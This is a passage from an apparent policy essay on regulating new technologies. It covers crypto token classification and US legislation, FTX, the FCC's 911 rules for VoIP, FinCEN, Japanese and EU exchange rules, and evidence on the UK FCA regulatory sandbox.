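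The case of LBRY, a small company that ran a video-sharing network, shows how the earlier uncertainty could harm a business. The SEC sued it in 2021 for selling its token, LBRY Credits, without registration, but did not accuse it of fraud. LBRY said that many people bought the token to use on the network, which was already running. It lost in 2022 because it had also told buyers that its work would raise the price, and it announced in 2023 that it was closing. The agencies name LBRY Credits as a digital commodity in a footnote to the 2026 document. This doesn't contradict the judgment, which concerned how the company had sold the token. Still, the distinction between a token and the promises made about it would have been useful to LBRY before it started selling.

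### Why a later SEC could undo it

A new majority of SEC commissioners could withdraw the interpretation almost as quickly as the current majority issued it. Proskauer's *SEC Releases Commission Interpretation on Application of Securities Laws to Digital Assets* explains that the agency did not have to propose it and answer public comments first. The SEC asked for comments when it published the interpretation and said it might revise it. To repeal a binding rule, the SEC would have to go through rulemaking again and give reasons that could survive in court. Repealing a statute would require votes in both houses of Congress and, normally, the president's signature.

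The Howey test remains the law, and judges may apply it differently from the SEC. Law firms disagree about how likely that is. Chapman and Cutler's *SEC and CFTC Issue Landmark Interpretation on Crypto Assets* (2026) describes the interpretation as an acknowledgment of what judges had already agreed on. The judges in the Ripple and Coinbase cases did agree on one point, as both treated the token as separate from the transaction. But Paul, Weiss, another law firm, notes that courts have found investment contracts without any particular explicit promise, and Judges Rakoff and Torres had disagreed about sales on exchanges.

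State securities laws are another risk because the interpretation doesn't settle how they apply, according to Venable's *New Paradigm for Crypto Assets* (2026). Oregon sued Coinbase under state securities law in April 2025, two months after the SEC dropped its own case against the company.

The SEC has started to write more durable rules. On 18 August 2026 it proposed Regulation Crypto Assets, its first rule specifically for token offerings. WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026) summarises the proposal, under which issuers could raise up to $5 million over four years under one exemption from registration, or up to $75 million a year under another. Some tokens would fall outside the definition of an investment contract under a conditional safe harbour, and the rule would override some state laws. The public comment period closed on 20 October.

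### Congress acts on stablecoins only

Stablecoins were the easiest tokens for Congress to put in a category of their own because most of them serve a single purpose, but their status had been uncertain before then. In 2023 SEC staff told Paxos, which issued a dollar-backed stablecoin, that they might recommend suing it for not registering the coin as a security. They dropped the matter a year later.

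The GENIUS Act, signed on 18 July 2025, created the "payment stablecoin", a token for making payments that its issuer must redeem for a fixed amount of money. Only approved issuers may offer one in the United States. They must hold a dollar of cash or similarly safe assets for every dollar of tokens and publish what their reserves contain every month, and they may not pay holders interest. In return, their stablecoins are not securities. The law takes effect no later than 18 January 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works. TerraUSD, the Terraform stablecoin that collapsed in 2022, could not have met the reserve requirement because it relied mainly on trading with a sister token to hold its price.

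The CLARITY Act would do the same for most other tokens. The House passed a version in July 2025. The Senate's version would divide oversight between the two agencies and give the CFTC the larger share, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). Opponents say the industry prefers the CFTC, the smaller agency, because it expects lighter treatment. Crypto executives deny this.

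On 15 September 2026 the Clarity Act got 49 votes in the Senate, short of the 60 it needed to advance. All the Democrats and four Republicans voted against it (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). One dispute is whether companies could avoid securities law by selling something like a share in token form. Senator Cynthia Lummis, who supports the bill, says the bill already covers anything "economically or functionally equivalent to a security".

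Democrats won both chambers in November, and the bill lapses if it doesn't pass by 3 January 2027. In *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, Daodu (2026) thought in mid-November that the bill was unlikely to pass in time and that a Democratic rewrite was more probable. SEC chairman Paul Atkins had called the March interpretation a bridge while Congress worked on legislation, according to Deloitte's *SEC and CFTC Issue Interpretive Release on Crypto Assets* (2026). Most tokens may now depend on the interpretation for much longer than he implied.

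### Was the law clear all along?

Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from 2021 to January 2025, maintained that most tokens were securities and that the industry knew it. "Not liking the message isn't the same thing as not receiving it," he said in 2023. His supporters see the Howey test's vagueness as a strength. The Supreme Court wanted a definition flexible enough to cover new schemes, and later courts have applied it to ones involving beavers, chinchillas and Scotch whisky. If the law had a precise list of securities, they argue, promoters would soon design tokens that weren't on it.

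The SEC's record in court supports part of this view. It won against Kik and LBRY, and in 2020 it stopped the messaging company Telegram from issuing a token for which investors had paid $1.7 billion. Telegram agreed to return more than $1.2 billion of it. This is unusually good evidence that the SEC prevented harm, or at least got money returned, because it acted before Telegram delivered the tokens.

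Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm, counted 70 SEC enforcement actions on crypto under Jay Clayton and 125 under his successor, Gary Gensler. Penalties in Gensler's term totaled about $6 billion, of which roughly $4.5 billion came from the Terraform settlement. Terraform was already bankrupt, and the SEC agreed to let other creditors be paid first, so the penalty total is a poor measure of what investors recovered.

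The losses that Americans reported to the FBI from crypto-related fraud rose from $5.6 billion in 2023 to $9.3 billion in 2024. Much of the money went to criminals who befriended people online and persuaded them to use fake investment sites. A decision about bitcoin's legal status would not have stopped them, and prosecutors did not need one to punish fraud, which is a crime whatever the victim thinks he is buying. Terraform's founder, Do Kwon, pleaded guilty to conspiracy and wire fraud and was sentenced to 15 years in prison in December 2025.

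The SEC may have done more good by stopping products before they launched. In September 2021 it threatened to sue Coinbase over a planned service that would pay customers interest for lending their stablecoins, and Coinbase cancelled it. The next year several crypto lenders failed, including Celsius, which owed its customers about $4.7 billion. Coinbase's version might have been safer, so this doesn't prove that the threat saved anyone money. But Celsius carried on until it ran out of cash, which suggests that such threats work best on companies that are already fairly careful.

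Critics say firms could not learn their duties without getting sued. Their best example is ether. Hinman had said in 2018 that it wasn't part of a securities transaction, and the CFTC treated it as a commodity. In March 2023, New York's attorney general alleged in court that it was a security. The following month, Gensler would not tell a congressional committee whether it was one. Ether was then the second most valuable token and had been on sale for almost nine years.

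Coinbase formally asked the SEC for rules in July 2022. The SEC sued it 11 months later and then refused the request in a short letter. In January 2025 a federal appeals court held that the agency had not adequately explained its refusal, though the court did not order the SEC to write rules.

Even firms that accepted that their tokens were securities had trouble complying. Securities can trade publicly only through registered intermediaries, and for years hardly any of these could handle tokens. This is a serious problem when people need a token to pay a network's fees. Blockstack, a New York software company, got the SEC's permission for a public token sale in 2019, but the process took about ten months and reportedly cost $2 million. The sale raised $23 million.

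The critics are right about trading on exchanges, where even two federal judges in the same courthouse disagreed. They are less convincing about companies that sold tokens to fund a product that didn't exist. After the DAO report, such a company could expect securities law to apply, and a regulator had told Kik as much. The SEC could have written a rule for exchanges and kept the flexible test for fundraising, but it chose to use lawsuits for both.

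Enforcement also hurt some of the people it was meant to protect. After the SEC sued Ripple, Coinbase and other US exchanges stopped trading XRP, and its price fell by more than half within weeks. Ordinary holders bore that loss, and many had bought on exchanges, in the kind of sale that Torres later found lawful. Ripple had far more money than LBRY and could afford to fight the case, at a cost its chief executive put at more than $100 million.

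### Did companies move abroad?

The crypto exchange Bittrex closed its US business in 2023, blaming the regulatory climate, just before the SEC sued it. Coinbase kept its headquarters in the United States but opened a derivatives exchange in Bermuda. Electric Capital, a crypto venture firm, estimated that the US share of the world's blockchain developers fell from about 40% in 2018 to 29% in 2022.

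The developer figures are weak evidence of the SEC's effect. A country's share can fall because the industry is growing elsewhere, and developers in India or Nigeria could take up crypto regardless of what Gensler did. Much of the industry had also started abroad. Binance, the largest exchange, began in Asia in 2017 and left China when its government banned crypto exchanges.

One argument for the EU's crypto regulation is that clearer rules can attract firms, but they can also drive out firms that don't want to follow them. A better measure of the harm from unclear rules would be the number of companies that left even though they would have accepted reasonable duties, but nobody seems to have counted them. Many token issuers refused to sell to Americans. From the SEC's point of view, that was partly the law working as intended, because an unregistered offering should not reach the US public.

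### FTX

FTX was a crypto exchange based in the Bahamas that collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had let his trading firm, Alameda Research, take customers' deposits to cover losses, investments and political donations. The judge who sentenced him to 25 years in prison put the customers' losses at $8 billion. The bankruptcy estate later repaid most customers the full November 2022 value of their holdings, so they missed the large rise in crypto prices that followed.

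What Bankman-Fried did was plainly fraud. Taking money that people have left with you for safekeeping is illegal whether it is in dollars, bitcoin or shares, so the jury didn't have to classify any token to convict him. The SEC's first case against him concerned shares in FTX itself, which were obviously securities.

But fraud law mostly works after the money has gone. A stockbroker must keep customers' assets separate, file regular financial reports and allow inspections. No federal regulator imposed those duties on a US exchange that only bought and sold crypto, because the SEC said such exchanges should register as securities businesses and the exchanges said they had no securities to register. Two parts of the FTX group that did face such duties, a derivatives business called LedgerX under CFTC supervision and the Japanese subsidiary under Japan's rules for crypto exchanges, still had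 their customers' money when the group collapsed.

A new legal category would not by itself have protected FTX's customers. The Bahamas had passed a law specifically for crypto businesses in 2020, and FTX's local company was registered under it. Customers at LedgerX and in Japan were protected because the companies had to keep customer assets separate from their own, and a regulator checked that they did. American law would also have had limited reach over FTX's main exchange, which officially did not accept US customers.

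The March 2026 interpretation does not impose such a duty on US exchanges. Neither does the SEC's proposed rule, because it covers token sales, not the registration of intermediaries. The CLARITY Act would have made exchanges register and hold customers' assets separately. Without it, an American who leaves bitcoin with an exchange relies mainly on state licensing rules and the exchange's own promises.

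## Can duties be imposed without deciding what the product is?

Regulators can impose duties without first classifying a product by using a functional definition, which looks at what the product does, or an activity-based rule, which looks at what a person or firm does. For example, FTX's Japanese subsidiary had to keep customers' assets separate from its own because it ran a crypto exchange, and nobody first had to decide whether bitcoin was more like a security or a commodity.

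The difference between a functional definition and an activity-based rule matters most when products change. A firm may be able to escape the definition by altering one feature of its product, but to escape the rule it has to give up the activity or persuade a court that it never carried it out. Many laws combine the two, defining a type of service by its function and then regulating anyone who provides it.

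### Internet phones and emergency calls

In the early 2000s, companies such as Vonage began selling phone service over broadband, called voice over internet protocol (VoIP). US communications law had two categories that might have covered it. Providers of a "telecommunications service" are common carriers, which must serve the public on reasonable terms and connect with other carriers. Providers of an "information service" have far fewer duties. The FCC began a proceeding on VoIP and similar services in 2004.

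Meanwhile, some VoIP customers could not reach 911. The 911 system used a caller's phone number to find the nearest emergency call centre. But a VoIP customer in Washington could choose an area code from anywhere in the country, and some services worked wherever the customer had an internet connection. Providers had no duty to fix this, and they sent 911 calls to the call centres' administrative lines, which had no staff for emergencies.

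According to a timeline in Urgent Communications' *Public safety gets its wish*, a Houston teenager could not get through to 911 on 2 February 2005 after an intruder shot her parents. It also records that three-month-old Julia Waller died in Florida on 24 March after her mother, Cheryl, could not reach 911 on a Vonage phone. Abramson (2005) reported in *Internet Phone Firms Ordered to Ensure 911 Service* that Cheryl Waller told the FCC she had dialled several times and got a recording each time.

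The FCC adopted a binding rule on 19 May, less than four months after the Houston shooting. In *E911 Requirements for IP-Enabled Services* (2005), it defined an "interconnected VoIP service" as one that meets all these conditions:

- It allows two-way voice conversation in real time.
- It requires a broadband connection at the user's location.
- It requires equipment that works with internet protocol.
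- It lets users generally receive calls from the public telephone network and make calls to it.

The FCC gave providers of such a service 120 days from the rule's effective date to start sending 911 calls to the right local call centre, along with a callback number and the customer's registered address. It expressly declined to decide whether the service was a telecommunications service or an information service. It based the requirement on what customers expect. People who can call any ordinary phone, and get calls from one, will reasonably assume that 911 works too. They are much less likely to assume that about voice chat in a video game, which the definition leaves out.

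The FCC let providers choose their own technical method. It also accepted a registered address in place of the caller's actual location, because providers could not reliably track customers who moved around.

AT&T had warned that such a deadline might force it to cut off some customers, according to RCR Wireless News' *Wireless had years to deploy E911, VoIP to be given 120 days*. In November the FCC told providers they didn't have to disconnect anyone. But it expected them to stop marketing the service and accepting new customers wherever they could not deliver 911 calls, according to InternetNews' *Court*. This resembled the freeze that might have suited e-cigarettes, since existing customers kept their phone service while the providers' growth depended on fixing the problem.

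### The challenge in court

Five VoIP companies sued, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against them in *Nuvio Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (Griffith, 2006). The companies argued that nobody could meet the deadline for customers who moved around or used distant area codes. But Vonage, the largest provider, had already arranged to do so across Verizon's 28-state territory, using another company's technology. The companies also complained that the FCC had given mobile phone firms much longer. The court accepted the FCC's answer that VoIP providers could reuse equipment developed for mobile phones, and held that the agency could weigh the burden of a short deadline against the risk to lives.

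The companies had a fairer complaint that the FCC made them use the emergency network without ordering the local phone companies that controlled it to give them access. The court rejected this argument too, but in 2008 Congress largely addressed the complaint by requiring whoever controls access to the emergency call centres to let VoIP providers connect. The same law wrote the VoIP providers' 911 duty into statute.

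*Nuvio* is weaker support for regulating before classifying than it looks, because the companies' main arguments did not dispute the FCC's power to regulate first. The agency had relied on its general duty to promote safety through communications and on its control of US phone numbers, which the providers used. Four years later, the same court rejected the FCC's attempt to regulate Comcast's broadband service on similarly general authority. The 911 rule had a stronger legal basis because Congress had told the FCC to make 911 the universal emergency number, and the 2008 law then removed most of the remaining doubt.

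### One definition, many duties

The FCC went on using the 2005 definition, adding duties as problems came up.

| Year | Duty added for interconnected VoIP providers |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Help law enforcement carry out lawful wiretaps |
| 2006 | Pay into the fund that subsidises phone service in places such as remote areas |
| 2007 | Protect customers' call records, serve disabled users, and let customers keep their number when they switch |
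| 2009 | Give notice before ending a service |
| 2012 | Report outages |
| 2025 | Certify compliance with robocall and national security rules, if the provider gets phone numbers directly |

*Advancing IP Interconnection* (Geiser, Hedayati and colleagues, 2026) describes most of the additions up to 2009. The later additions responded to problems that the FCC could hardly have planned for in 2005. It extended outage reporting because it lacked detailed information about a series of serious VoIP failures. In 2025 it was trying to stop robocallers who used VoIP providers to get around its earlier protections.

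The wiretap duty came from a different law, which tests whether a service replaces a substantial part of local phone service. The FCC applied that law to interconnected VoIP in 2005. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision by two votes to one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *D.C. Circuit Affirms FCC CALEA Broadband Order* (2006). VoIP providers therefore became telecommunications carriers for wiretap purposes while their status under the main communications law remained undecided.

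During the same twenty years, the FCC reversed its classification of broadband and repeatedly lost in court. The duties it imposed on VoIP have been much more stable. This is partly because VoIP providers had less at stake than broadband companies, and partly because each duty dealt with a narrow problem and usually had a specific statute behind it.

### What the FCC still cannot do

The FCC has never settled how to classify VoIP. In its 2025 notice *Advancing IP Interconnection*, it reported that VoIP made up 74.5% of residential and 80.2% of business landline service by June 2024, and asked what power it had to make VoIP providers connect with one another.

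That duty is hard to add piecemeal because the statute imposes it on telecommunications carriers. Geiser and colleagues, who represent two advocacy groups and a telecommunications union, argue that the FCC's authority over VoIP has depended on VoIP's connection to the old phone network. They say that as companies retire that network, a large provider could refuse a competitor's calls or charge too much to complete them. In May 2026, the union petitioned the FCC to classify VoIP, according to Roth Jackson's *VoIP, Title II and the Briar Patch*. The advocates' argument about connection is stronger than their claim that the 911 duty is also in danger, which seems overstated given the 2008 statute.

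Classification could also take protections away. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) warns that calling all VoIP a telecommunications service could make it harder to hold providers responsible for fraudulent calls. One reason is that the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues deceptive businesses, generally has no power over companies when they act as common carriers.

The definition is also becoming outdated. Its last condition depends on a "public switched telephone network" that companies are replacing, and the FCC has asked whether the wording needs to change. Even if a functional definition outlasts an argument about classification, it can go out of date if it describes the product by its relation to another technology.

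### Users, exchangers and administrators

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that enforces money-laundering rules, dealt with bitcoin by looking at people instead of products. US rules already covered businesses that accept money, or "other value that substitutes for currency", from one person and send it to another. In March 2013, FinCEN published guidance on how those rules applied to virtual currencies (FinCEN, 2013).

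- A user obtains virtual currency to buy goods or services, and has no duties under these rules.
- An exchanger is in the business of swapping virtual currency for ordinary money or for other virtual currency.
- An administrator is in the business of issuing a virtual currency and has the authority to withdraw it from circulation.

According to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury, exchangers and administrators are money transmitters if they accept and transmit virtual currency, or buy or sell it, unless an exemption applies. Money transmitters must register with FinCEN, run an anti-money-laundering programme, keep records and report suspicious transactions. The same person can be a user when buying a laptop with bitcoin and an exchanger when running a trading business.

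The government soon enforced the rule behind the guidance, which was binding even though the guidance was not. In May 2013 US authorities seized money from the American subsidiary of Mt. Gox, a Tokyo company that was then the largest bitcoin exchange, because the subsidiary had not registered. In 2015, more than five years before the SEC sued Ripple over XRP, FinCEN fined the company $700,000 for selling the token without registering and without proper controls. Nobody had to apply the Howey test to impose that fine. Binance pleaded guilty in 2023 to breaking these rules, among others, and agreed to pay more than $4 billion.

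FinCEN established clearer law than the SEC did, and four years before the SEC's report on The DAO, but it had an easier question to answer. Criminals can launder money through a token whether or not its buyers expect a profit, so FinCEN didn't need to consider what the issuer had promised. The SEC's disclosure duties exist to help people judge an investment, so the SEC had to determine whether a token's buyers were investing.

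Registering with FinCEN as a money transmitter also did not oblige an exchange under federal law to keep customers' coins safe. Mt. Gox registered in mid-2013 and collapsed eight months later, having lost track of about 850,000 bitcoins, most of which belonged to customers. It later found around 200,000 of them.

### Japan after Mt. Gox

Japan passed a law in 2016 that took effect in April 2017 and required crypto exchanges to register with its Financial Services Agency. The law defined virtual currency by function, roughly as electronic value, other than ordinary money, that the general public can buy, sell and use for payment. Exchanges had to identify customers, keep customers' assets separate from their own and have an accountant check the separation.

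The first version of Japan's law did not prevent large thefts. In January 2018 hackers took tokens worth about $530 million from Coincheck, an exchange that the law allowed to keep operating while the regulator considered its application to register. Coincheck had kept the tokens in a wallet connected to the internet, and it repaid customers from its own money. That September hackers stole about $60 million from Zaif, an exchange that had already registered. Japan then tightened the law. Since May 2020 exchanges have had to keep at least 95% of customers' tokens offline, hold enough tokens of their own to match the rest, and put customers' cash in trust.

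When FTX failed in November 2022, Japan's Financial Services Agency ordered FTX Japan to suspend business and keep its assets in the country. Customers could start withdrawing on 21 February 2023. They could take out their tokens rather than cash, so they stood to gain from any later rise in price. Most customers of FTX's main exchange waited until 2025 to be paid in cash.

Japan's rules probably explain much of this difference. FTX Japan held customers' assets separately, and its lawyers concluded that those assets did not belong to the bankrupt company, so other creditors had no claim on them. The regulator's order also made it harder for the failing parent to take anything out. But FTX had bought the Japanese business only that April, and had little time to merge its separate wallets and staff with the system that had let Alameda use customers' deposits. Seven months of owning one subsidiary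 can't show how well the rules would have protected customers from an owner who spent several years trying to get around them.

The rules have not stopped theft either. In May 2024 hackers took about $300 million in bitcoin from DMM Bitcoin, a registered exchange. Its parent group covered the loss and the exchange closed. A duty to keep customers' assets separate protects them from the company's other creditors, but after a theft customers still depend on someone having the money to replace the stolen assets.

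### The EU's list of services

The EU's Markets in Crypto-AssetsRegulation (MiCA) became law in 2023. It lists ten services, including holding tokens for customers, running a trading platform, exchanging tokens for money, and giving advice. A firm that provides any of these as a business needs a licence from one EU country, which lets it operate throughout the EU. The rules for service providers took effect on 30 December 2024, although countries could let existing firms continue without a licence until 1 July 2026.

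The duties depend on the service. A firm that holds customers' tokens must keep them separate from its own, so that its creditors can't claim them if it fails, and must send customers a statement at least every three months. If it loses tokens through an incident it is responsible for, such as a failure of its own security, it must compensate customers up to the tokens' market value at the time of the loss.

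MiCA still depends partly on how an asset is classified. It applies only to assets that use a distributed ledger or similar technology, and it excludes tokens that already count as financial instruments, such as tokenized shares. Firms must therefore determine whether a token falls under MiCA or ordinary investment law. But most of them must protect customers' assets either way, which is not true of US exchanges.

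It is too early to say how well MiCA protects customers when a large firm fails. Uneven licensing is one concern. In July 2025 the EU's securities authority found that Malta's regulator had licensed a crypto firm before resolving some significant issues, and a firm licensed in Malta can serve customers in Germany.

### One firm under three kinds of rule

Suppose a firm stores tokens for 50,000 customers. It holds the private keys, the secret codes that authorise transfers, so it can move, lose or steal the tokens. A regulator wants it to keep the tokens separate, keep accurate records and return tokens on request.

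Under a status test, the duties apply only if the tokens are securities. The firm must find out how each issuer sold its token and what the issuer promised, though the firm had no part in either. A token's status could change when its issuer keeps those promises. Two customers who lose the same amount in the same theft might also have different protection because they held different tokens.

A functional definition might cover "an online wallet that stores customers' private keys and lets them send tokens through an app". A firm can tell whether it is covered by looking at its own service. But if it drops the app and takes instructions by phone, it falls outside the definition even though its customers are no safer.

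An activity-based rule might cover anyone who controls other people's assets as a business. It would apply to a phone service as well as an app, and to paper certificates held in a vault.

| | What the firm must find out | If it accepts a new token | If customers must approve each transfer with their own key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status test | Whether each token is a security | It must classify the new token | The token's status stays the same |
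| Functional definition | Whether its service has the listed features | Nothing changes | The answer depends on how the definition describes key storage |
| Activity-based rule | Whether it controls other people's assets | Nothing changes | It may fall outside the rule, because it can't move tokens alone |

Some wallets require two keys for a transfer, and the customer holds one of them. FinCEN said in 2019 that a company that only supplies the second approval is not a money transmitter. This is sensible because the company can't take the tokens on its own. A firm that changes its product to avoid a duty may also remove the reason for it, and a well-drafted activity-based rule makes this more likely.

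### "Same activity, same risk, same regulation"

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, took this approach in its 2023 recommendations on crypto, which are based on the principle of "same activity, same risk, same regulation". Under this principle, a company that lends or holds customers' assets shouldn't get lighter rules because it uses a blockchain. The principle has an obvious appeal for incumbents such as taxi owners. British regulators reason similarly when they state that existing law covers AI agents.

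One difficulty is that the same activity can carry different risks depending on which company does it. Fernando Restoy of the Bank for International Settlements argued in *Fintech Regulation* (2021) that authorities sometimes need stricter rules for particular kinds of company. A bank and an online lender may make identical loans, but the bank funds them with deposits that customers can withdraw at any time. If the bank fails, panic can spread to other banks. This risk comes from combining lending with deposits, so a rule that covered only lending would miss it.

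Copying the rules for shares could leave customers whose crypto is held for them with too little protection. If a thief gets into a stockbroker's system and transfers shares, the companies that keep the records can often reverse the transfer, but normally nobody can reverse a bitcoin transfer. Japan therefore needed a rule that 95% of customers' crypto be kept offline, and a regulator that only copied its stockbroking rules would not have written one.

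People also disagree about what the activity is. In May 2023 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended regulating consumer trading in tokens such as bitcoin as gambling, arguing that this followed from the government's own principle of "same risk, same regulatory outcome". The government rejected the recommendation and continued to treat such trading as a financial service. Both sides accepted the principle, but it could not settle the dispute because someone still had to decide whether buying bitcoin was more like buying shares or placing a bet.

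The slogan works best when a regulator starts from a specific harm. "Customers should get their assets back if the company fails" is a much better guide to drafting than "crypto exchanges should follow the rules for stock exchanges", because crypto exchanges usually also act as brokers and custodians.

### Products at the edge of a definition

Firms have good reason to study a definition's wording. Grennan (2026) observes in *FinTech Regulation in the United States* that developers of crypto-based financial services make small design choices to remove any expectation of profit and so avoid the Howey test. Phone companies have also tried to fall outside a definition. Some carriers inflated the number of incoming calls to their networks because long-distance companies had to pay them for each one. After the FCC restricted this, local carriers routed calls through internet-based providers and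 claimed they no longer met the definition. The FCC then extended its rules to those providers.

A product can also fall outside a definition without its maker trying to evade it. The 2005 VoIP definition covered services that could both call ordinary phones and receive calls from them. Skype had sold these as separate products since before the rule existed. A customer who bought only outgoing calls might still try to dial 911 in an emergency. In 2019 the FCC extended the definition to outgoing-only services, but just for the 911 rules.

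In May 2025 Tin Can, a company that makes an internet phone for children, asked the FCC to rule that its service was not interconnected VoIP. Parents choose a small number of outside contacts, and the phone can't call or receive calls from anyone else. The answer may depend on whether a child with these limits can "generally" make and receive calls.

In April 2026 the FCC declined to decide what Tin Can's service was in *Far Homes, Inc. d/b/a Tin Can, Petition for Declaratory Ruling* (2026), and its staff said they didn't have enough information. The staff waived some rules that might apply to the service, including daily reporting during disasters, for two years or until it reached 250,000 subscribers, but they did not waive any 911 duties. Tin Can asked again in August, and the FCC invited comments until 8 September.

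The waiver is a good example of how to handle an uncertain case. A small company avoids costs that would do little for its customers, parents can still expect 911 to work, and the relief ends automatically if the product becomes popular. It also shows that functional definitions create their own classification disputes. Twenty years after the FCC avoided deciding whether VoIP was a telecommunications service, a company was asking it to decide whether a phone counted as VoIP.

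### When nobody runs the service

Activity-based rules need somebody to carry out the activity. Some crypto services run on programs that nobody can change or switch off once they are on a blockchain. Tornado Cash, for example, mixed tokens from many people to hide the tokens' origins. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on it in 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Treasury could not block the unchangeable programs under the sanctions law, because nobody owned them or could stop others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

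MiCA leaves out services that are fully decentralised and have no intermediary. This is reasonable up to a point, since a duty to keep records or compensate customers needs someone to perform it. But many services that call themselves decentralised have a company that runs the website, developers who can update the program, or a few large holders who control the votes. A regulator could give each of them duties based on what they control. For example, it could require the website's owner to warn users and block known thieves, and anyone who can change the program to test updates and report faults. If no one has control, the regulator can still act on the businesses around the service, such as the exchanges where people turn tokens into ordinary money, which FinCEN's rules already cover.

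## Do regulatory sandboxes work?

An activity-based rule has to spell out what firms must do, and a regulator may know too little about a new product to write one. A regulatory sandbox lets officials watch the product in use before they write the rule. Supporters expect sandboxes to bring useful products to market sooner and to help regulators learn enough to write better rules. Researchers have mostly tested the narrower question of whether participating firms grow faster or raise more money.

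### How the British sandbox runs

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, opened the first sandbox in 2016. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* set five conditions for applicants:

- The firm plans to serve the UK market, and its product either involves an activity the FCA regulates or helps other firms carry one out.
- The product is new, or clearly different from what is already on sale.
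- Customers would benefit from it, and the firm has considered how to protect them.
- The firm is ready to test, with a plan, enough resources and a way to compensate customers if something goes wrong.
- The firm needs the FCA's support, for example because its product doesn't easily fit the existing rules.

The last condition favours products that are hard to classify, because a firm whose business model plainly fits the rules has a weaker case for admission.

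FCA staff screen each application in two or three weeks, and a panel of senior officials then takes 8 to 12 weeks to review those that pass, according to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*. An accepted firm prepares its test with a case officer. If the test involves a regulated activity, the firm must first get authorisation, normally with restrictions, such as a cap on the number of customers or a limit on the kinds of customer it can serve. Tests usually last about six months.

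A 2022 FCA guide lists the other tools. Staff can tell a firm informally how they think the rules apply to it, or give it formal guidance. They can waive some of the FCA's own rules, though not an Act of Parliament. They can also promise in a letter not to take enforcement action over the test if the firm keeps to the agreed plan. The letter binds only the FCA, so a customer who loses money can still sue. According to the guide, the sandbox "is not a regulatory exempt space" and excludes tests that involve taking deposits or underwriting insurance.

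At the end of the sandbox test, the firm reports its results, and if it has a restricted authorisation, it must apply to have the restrictions lifted. The FCA can therefore decide before the product spreads, an opportunity American regulators did not have with e-cigarettes.

Until 2021 the FCA admitted firms in batches called cohorts. The FCA (2026) disclosed in a freedom-of-information response that it had accepted 166 of the 501 applications to its seven cohorts. Firms can now apply at any time. In the year to March 2026 the FCA received 142 applications and accepted 14. The FCA's *Theme 4*, a page of performance figures, reports that 59% of rejected applications failed to show a need for support and 58% failed on innovation. A regulator can supervise the participants in such a small scheme much more closely than the FAA supervised the holders of its drone exemptions, but the scheme changes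 nothing for almost all other firms in the industry.

### Did the firms do better?

About 90% of the firms that finished testing in the FCA sandbox's first cohort went on to prepare for a wider launch, according to the ScaleUp Institute's *Scaleup programmes*. The sandbox may not be the reason, because the FCA had picked firms with a working product, a plan and money, which might well have launched anyway. This problem is called selection bias. The people or firms in a programme differ from those outside it in ways that also affect the result, so a simple comparison wrongly credits the programme with the difference.

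Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, tried to separate the two. They started with the 111 companies that entered the British sandbox between 2016 and 2019. (The FCA accepted 131 applications in those cohorts but names a firm only once testing begins, which probably explains the gap.) They dropped companies more than seven years old and those with missing data. They then paired each remaining company with a start-up from the same industry that was founded in the same year and had never been in the sandbox, chosen at random from a database of high-growth start-ups. This produced 46 pairs with annual accounts and 38 with fundraising records.

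The pairs allow two comparisons. "In versus out" compares sandbox companies with their matches to show whether the FCA admitted stronger companies. "Before versus after" tracks whether the sandbox companies improved after they entered. The averages are below.

| | Matched companies | Sandbox companies | Sandbox companies before entry | Sandbox companies after entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 10.6 | 22.3 | 18.9 | 25.3 |
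| Assets | £4.4m | £2.9m | £2.2m | £3.6m |
| Liabilities | £0.9m | £3.2m | £3.0m | £3.5m |
| Chance of raising capital in a given quarter | 12.8% | 17.4% | 19.6% | 16.2% |

Sandbox companies had more staff and more debts than their matches and raised capital more often. These differences were statistically significant, but the difference in assets was not. None of the changes after entry was significant, with or without controls for a company's age, industry and location and for the calendar year. The researchers concluded that the sandbox mostly screened for better companies and did little to speed them up.

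This is weaker evidence against a benefit than it first appears, because 38 pairs is a small sample. A company's chance of raising capital in a given quarter fell by an estimated 1.4 percentage points after entry, but the figures in the paper imply a margin of error from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of nearly 6. A 6-point rise would be a big help, given a typical rate of 15%. The researchers also compared sandbox companies only with each other, using differences in when they entered. In that comparison, staff numbers grew after entry, though the result was significant only at the loose 10% level.

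The FCA's entry conditions may also hide a benefit of the sandbox. Its guide expects applicants to have already raised the money for their test, so a company that has just raised it will look unusually successful in the months before entry and then seem to slow down.

### Why another study found 15% more funding

Hellmann and colleagues describe a competing study by Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche, who also compared British sandbox companies before and after entry. Cornelli and colleagues found that entry was associated with a higher chance of raising funds and an increase of about 15% in the average amount raised.

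Hellmann and colleagues think the difference comes at least partly from the two teams' statistical models. Cornelli and co-authors let the effect of entry vary with fixed characteristics of each company, while Hellmann's team only controlled for such characteristics and estimated one effect for all companies. When the effect can vary, the main estimate may describe a particular type of company instead of the average one. The results also conflict less than they seem to. Hellmann's team estimated that the amount raised rose after entry, but so imprecisely that a gain of 15% would fit their data as well as no gain.

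Following the same company over time removes one kind of selection bias, since a well-run company is compared with itself, but it doesn't remove bias from timing. Firms apply when they are nearly ready to launch, which is also when investors like to fund them, so funding could rise after entry even if the FCA did nothing beyond admitting them. The Global City's *When regulation enables innovation*, on a site that promotes London as a financial centre, cites the 15% as part of an advantage that the UK "deliberately created". A study that cannot assign companies to the sandbox at random doesn't support such a confident statement.

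The FCA could have settled much of this by using a lottery to admit some borderline applicants. It had 501 applications for 166 places, so it probably had enough candidates of similar quality, and those who lost the lottery would have made a far better comparison group than start-ups from a database.

### Effects on other companies

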